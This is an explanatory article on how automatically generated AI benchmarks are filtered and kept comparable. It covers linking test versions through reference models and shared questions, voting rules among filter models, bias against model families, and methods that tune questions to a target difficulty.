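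SimpleQA was thus nearly saturated within five months for a model with a browser. It remained useful for longer as a test of memory, but testers have since turned to other benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* does not list SimpleQA among its current or legacy tests. Instead, it measures factual knowledge with its own 3,000 private questions, which models are less likely to have seen during training.

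### Running the generator again

Builders of an automatically generated test can respond to these problems by running the generator again with a newer filter model. Lee and colleagues designed DRBENCHER so that researchers can produce new questions on demand, leaving no fixed answer key for models to memorise or find. A human-written exam can't be replaced as easily. A regenerated test would also give stronger models room to improve again, but its scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

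In the simple formula, suppose the first version uses a filter model of ability 0 and has questions of difficulty 1, while the second uses a filter model of ability 3 and has questions of difficulty 4. Model A, with an ability of 2, scores 73% on the first version. Model B, a later model with an ability of 4, scores 50% on the second. B looks weaker when the two published scores are compared, although it would have scored 95% on the first version.

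#### Linking versions through reference models

One remedy is to have A take the second version too, where it scores 12%. The formula can be turned around to give the distance between a model and a test:

ability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score))

A scores 73% on the first version, which puts it one unit above that version, and 12% on the second, which puts it two units below. The second version is therefore three units harder. B scores 50% on the second version, so it is level with that version and three units above the first, which corresponds to a score of 95% on the first.

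Relying on a single reference model can be misleading, because a new version of the test may happen to suit it. The models used for filtering are especially poor references, because the version each one filtered would look harder than it is for other models. Several models that played no part in the filtering would give a better estimate. Open-weight models are convenient because researchers can keep running them after companies withdraw their older models. For a test with web access, researchers should run the reference models on both versions at about the same time, because last year's score may reflect web pages that have since changed or disappeared.

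People can also serve as a reference group, and their average ability changes much more slowly than models' does. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) collected 780 human responses in question-answering tournaments and compared people with models introduced between 2020 and 2024. But repeating such tournaments for every version of a benchmark would remove much of the cost advantage of automatic generation.

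#### Linking versions through shared questions

The other remedy is to carry some questions over from one version to the next. DRBENCHER's experiment with two filter models happens to provide such a set, because 89 questions passed both the gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick filters. Scores on these shared questions would show whether two groups of models differ in ability, and scores on the rest would show how much the two versions differ in difficulty.

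Shared questions no longer link versions reliably once they become too easy. If B solves 95% of 50 shared questions, the standard error is about three points. A true score of 92% would put B 2.4 units above those questions, and 98% would put it 3.9 units above them, so the estimate of B's ability is very rough. Builders who want to link versions should release each new version before the old one saturates. They also have to keep the shared questions private, or models may learn the answers and appear to improve.

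Two versions of a filtered test may differ in more than difficulty, even when they are well linked. When the same model writes and filters the questions, replacing it with a newer one also changes the test's typical topics and style. Builders can keep the old generator and change only the filter, as Lee and colleagues did with Llama 4 Maverick. But the old generator's ability may limit how hard the questions can get, and a stronger filter leaves fewer questions, a larger share of which are faulty.

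#### One name for several tests

Comparisons already go wrong without any regeneration, because several versions of Humanity's Last Exam are in use. Phan and colleagues maintain HLE-Rolling, whose questions change over time. Artificial Analysis has moved the original exam to its legacy list and now uses HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on how models should allocate computing time, uses the first 100 of the 668 questions that Zhai and colleagues confirmed without changes. A score on these 100 questions is not comparable with the 60.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, because it has a standard error of up to five points and the questions are less likely to contain errors than the exam's questions overall.

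Scores on a subset of an existing test are easy to relate to scores on the full test. If developers published which questions each model got right, anyone could recalculate the old scores on the smaller set without running a model again. This is not possible with an entirely new test. *LoHoSearch* (2026), for example, is a harder search test that discards questions an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 answers correctly in several attempts. Its scores can be related to BrowseComp's only through models tested on both.

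Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this for whole benchmarks. It uses models with scores on several tests to place the models and the tests on one scale, with a formula much like the one above. Builders of a regenerated test could use the same method by running a few older models on every new version and publishing their scores alongside those of the latest models.

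## Is it better to filter with several models or to aim for a set difficulty?

Filtering questions with only the model that generated them ties a test to that model's weaknesses. Builders can instead have several models vote on each question, compare a strong model with a weak one, or adjust the questions until a chosen model reaches a chosen score.

| Method | Keeps | Discards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
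| Self-filter | Questions the generator usually fails | Questions it usually solves | Repeated attempts by one model |
| Several filter models | Questions that enough of the models fail | The rest | The same attempts for every filter model |
| Strong–weak gap | Questions a strong model solves more often than a weak one | Questions on which the two do equally well or the weak one leads | Repeated attempts by two models |
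| Set difficulty | Every question from the chosen settings | Whole settings that prove too easy or too hard | Rounds of trial questions, and a program that can generate them |

### How the voting rule changes the test

Suppose model A writes six questions, and four models from different developers each attempt them once. Question 6 has a wrong gold answer. The results are invented.

| Question | Solved by | Self-filter by A | Discard if any model solves it | Discard if all solve it | Keep if at most half solve it |
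|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | discard | discard | discard | discard |
| 2 | A, B, C | discard | discard | keep | discard |
| 3 | B, C, D | keep | discard | keep | discard |
| 4 | A, B | discard | discard | keep | keep |
| 5 | D | keep | discard | keep | keep |
| 6 | none | keep | keep | keep | keep |

The "any" rule leaves only the faulty question, on which all four models score zero. The "all" rule drops only question 1, which every model solved, so the gaps between their scores stay the same. The "at most half" rule keeps questions 4, 5 and 6. Before filtering, B had four correct answers and the others had three each. On those three questions, A, B and D have one each and C has none.

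The rules also differ in how much they raise the share of faulty questions. Suppose 5% of the questions are faulty and each of four filter models independently solves 70% of the valid ones. By the formula given earlier, faulty questions make up 87% of those kept under the "any" rule, 13% under "at most half" and 6% under "all", compared with 15% for a single filter model. In practice, models fail many of the same questions, so the differences would be smaller.

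*HeurekaBench* uses the "all" rule with two models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, for its multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, a model judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, and the builders drop a question only if both models score above 3. The filter is meant to remove questions that an agent could answer from memory without analysing the data, but it keeps a question that GPT-4o can answer from memory if Claude can't. The builders drafted 82 questions of each type, two for each of 41 research findings, and had 50 of each left after this filter and a manual review.

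For ARCH-B, Parikh and García del Castillo y López applied the "at most half" rule using Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1. The filtering required 8,800 answers and sent 1,013 of the 2,200 questions to human review.

| Filter models that solved the question | Sent to review | Published | Share published | Accuracy of other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 147 | 33 | 22% | 28.7% |
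| 1 | 256 | 77 | 30% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 610 | 244 | 40% | 59.0% |

The last column is good evidence that the filter measured more than the four models' own weaknesses, because models outside the filter found the same questions hard. The share of questions published falls as more of the filter models fail them, as expected if faulty questions are concentrated among those that no model solves. However, the researchers also balanced the types of question, which may explain part of the pattern.

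A vote among models of very different strength leaves the best models less room to improve than a filter that uses only strong models. Every vote counts equally, so the rule can keep a question that the two best models solve if the two weakest fail it. Two of the four filter models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.0% and 71.5% on the finished test, while Pixtral Large scored 32.8%. GPT-4.1 ranked fourth of 25 models, ahead of GPT-5.5.

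### Does a group of filter models treat families more evenly?

Using several filter models should dilute the penalty that Phang and colleagues measured, just as *SILENCER* uses several generators to dilute the advantage of writing the test. Justin Li proved that a filter model's own vote can never raise its score, as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring. Question 2 in the example shows why. Two of the other three models had solved it, so A's vote decided whether it stayed. A solved it too, so the "at most half" rule discarded it. If A had failed, the question would have stayed and counted against A.

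Each model's vote matters less in a larger group. If every model independently solves 70% of the questions, one model's vote decides the outcome for 44% of all questions in a group of four and 17% in a group of ten.

The group also has to be varied. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, Li found that giving half the votes to one line of related models slightly disadvantaged models from that line that had not voted. He then examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose builders removed questions that many of their filter models solved. Half of those models came from the Llama 2 line. The ranking changed more than chance and difficulty would explain, mainly among Llama 2's descendants and among models that were close to guessing. This is the most direct evidence that a filter can affect a model's relatives, but the measured effect is modest.

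*RankLLM* (2026) suggests that few questions are hard for only one family. Among 30 models, a single family accounted for more than 90% of the failures, weighted by model strength, on 246 of 35,550 questions. None of the 246 was among the 1,000 hardest, but this is almost guaranteed because a question that most families solve can't rank as very hard. The 90% threshold also misses questions that one family fails more often than others, and these would be enough to produce a penalty.

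Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for family bias in *JMedEthicBench*, which tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. Five models wrote 3,350 requests, and five others, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, answered them. The researchers kept the 1,935 requests that at least two of the five refused. Refusing is the correct response, so this filter keeps questions on which its models succeed. Any bias should therefore raise the scores of those models' families, whereas a difficulty filter should lower them.

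Other models then turned the requests into conversations. For each of the Claude, Gemini and Qwen families, the researchers compared 300 conversations written by a model from that family with 300 written by models from other families. They scored the responses from 1 to 10 for safety, then subtracted each model's average and each question's average to adjust for differences between models and between questions. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations from their own family. The differences for Gemini (0.05 lower) and Qwen (0.09 lower) were not statistically significant.

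Liu and colleagues conclude that no family gains from familiarity, but this comparison measures the effect of who wrote the conversations, not of the filter. Claude's result may also come from the scale's upper limit. Claude models already averaged 8.8 out of 10, so if the conversations Claude wrote were milder, other models' scores could rise much more than Claude's.

To test the filter for bias, the researchers compared 15 models from the five filter families with three models from other developers. The first group averaged about 7.3 and the second about 6.2. A rank test found no significant difference, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the bias could be large. The Claude and GPT models account for the whole gap, possibly because they are safer. Three outside models are too few to show whether the gap comes from filter bias or a real difference in safety.

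A benchmark can use models from two families and still filter with only one. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had experts write business questions, each with a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each question, and Gemini Flash 3.5 marked the answers. If the answers covered more than 60% of the checklist on average over five attempts, the expert had to rewrite the question or the checklist. This took about 30 tries per question. Using a marker from another family avoids a model's bias towards its own answers, but only Claude Haiku's failures determined which questions stayed.

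The experts could also pass this filter by adding points to the checklist that the question didn't call for. In a blind evaluation, human-written answers covered 95% of the checklists for 33 questions. This is weak evidence that the checklists were fair, because the people who wrote the questions also wrote those answers and knew what the checklists contained.

### When a weak model beats a strong one

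Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and the gold answer is wrongly Sydney. A strong model nearly always answers Canberra and scores close to zero. A weak model sometimes answers Sydney, so it scores higher. On a sound question the strong model would normally score higher, so a higher score for the weak model suggests that the gold answer is wrong. This isn't proof, because the weak model may have been lucky or may have learned a fact that the strong one didn't.

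The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a filter that uses this idea to select web-search questions for training. The developers kept a question if a strong model's solve rate was at least 12.5 percentage points above a weak model's, or if the weak model never solved it. The second condition lets through questions that both models always fail, including those with a wrong gold answer that neither would give. To catch wrong gold answers, the developers also showed a model each question with its gold answer, and dropped the question if the model judged the answer invalid or preferred a common alternative.

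A small gap can easily arise by chance. If two equally good models each solve a question half the time and make eight attempts, the first has a 40% chance of finishing at least 12.5 points ahead of the second. This does little harm in training, because a model can still learn from questions that it sometimes solves. The filter is a more serious problem for a benchmark, because it selects questions on which the strong model beats the weak one. The finished test therefore can't compare the two fairly, and it may also favour models that resemble the strong one. Builders who want to catch errors could remove only the questions on which the weak model clearly leads and send those to a reviewer.

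### Adjusting questions until the score is right

*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) starts with a template whose parameters control how hard its questions are. In one template, pieces move and rotate on a square board, and a model must work out where they end up. Its parameters include the board's size, the number of moves and whether the board itself can rotate. A program generates the questions and computes the gold answers.

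The method, called BeTaL, uses a "designer" model to choose the parameters. In an example with invented scores, the target is 50% accuracy. The designer first proposes a small board with four moves, and the model being tested scores 90%. Given this result, the designer proposes twelve moves with rotation, and the score falls to 30%. It then proposes eight moves, and the model scores 54%. After ten rounds, BeTaL takes the setting whose score was closest to the target and generates a larger set of questions from it.

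In every experiment, the target was a set accuracy for OpenAI's o4-mini. The targets were 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The table gives the average distance from these targets, in percentage points, on new questions.

| Designer | Arithmetic | Moving pieces | Airline customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| Random search with feedback | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |

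A builder who aims for 50% would thus typically get between 37% and 63%. Dsouza and colleagues report that BeTaL comes two to four times closer to the target than the alternatives, but random search does better than this suggests. Averaged over the three designers, BeTaL's error is half that of random search on the airline task and less than a third lower on the other two. Each figure comes from only three runs, and the margins of error for BeTaL range from 4 to 13 points, so it isn't clear which designer is best.

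The method is also less precise on new questions than it appears during the search. With GPT-5 as the designer, the best settings for the moving pieces came within 0.4 points of the target on the trial questions but missed it by 5.3 points on new ones. Choosing the best of ten small trials favors lucky results, as it does when AutoBencher chooses a topic.

A template also limits the difficulties a builder can reach. The arithmetic questions missed the 25% target by the most, while for the other two tasks the 90% target was the hardest to reach. Even when the score matches the target, the questions may be hard for an uninteresting reason. Adding moves to a board puzzle mostly makes it longer, so a low score may reflect careless mistakes in tracking the moves more than poor spatial reasoning.

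The set difficulty applies only to models about as strong as o4-mini. Under the simple formula from the previous section, if one model scores 50% on a test, a model two units stronger scores 88%. Builders can run the search again with a newer model as the target, but they need to link the old and new versions.

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) aim for questions that each tested model passes about half the time, because these give the most information about its ability. Nine reference models attempt every question 40 times, and the results place the questions on a common scale of difficulty. A new model first receives questions from this collection. If they are all too easy or too hard, a search adds complications, such as a length limit, to simple requests until the model passes about half the time. The reference models then attempt the new questions,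 which join the same scale. Two models can therefore take different questions and still receive comparable scores.

This works less well when a new model is far ahead of the reference models. Suppose it is four units stronger than the best of them. On a question that the new model passes half the time, the best reference model passes only 1.8% of attempts and has a 48% chance of failing all 40. If every reference model fails every attempt, we can't tell from their results how hard the question is. Newer models therefore need to be added to the reference group as models improve.

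### Which method suits which questions

Aiming for a set difficulty is better when a program can generate questions at different levels. Builders then don't discard questions because a model solved them, so the share of faulty questions should stay close to the program's original error rate, although a setting that produces many faulty questions can still look hard. Builders can also combine the four difficulty targets that Dsouza and colleagues used into one test with easy and hard questions, which would distinguish between models for longer than a test at a single level.

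Many questions have no such parameters, including most of those about history and the buildings in ARCH-B. For these, several filter models are usually better than one. The builders should choose models of similar strength from different developers and leave them out of the final ranking. This spreads the penalty across model families, but people still have to check the remaining questions, and the test will still become too easy for newer models, as a self-filtered one does.

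DRBENCHER could use both methods. The six models' average accuracy fell as its questions became more complex, so its builders could adjust the number of entities and look-ups to reach a target score. This would probably not work in finance, where complexity made little difference. They would still need a closed-book filter, and running it with three models instead of one would take up to 30 attempts per question instead of 10. Using three models in the tool stage as well would bring the total to as many as 60. The 30 attempts with tools would be much slower than the others, so adding filter models to the closed-book stage would take less time than adding them to the tool stage.
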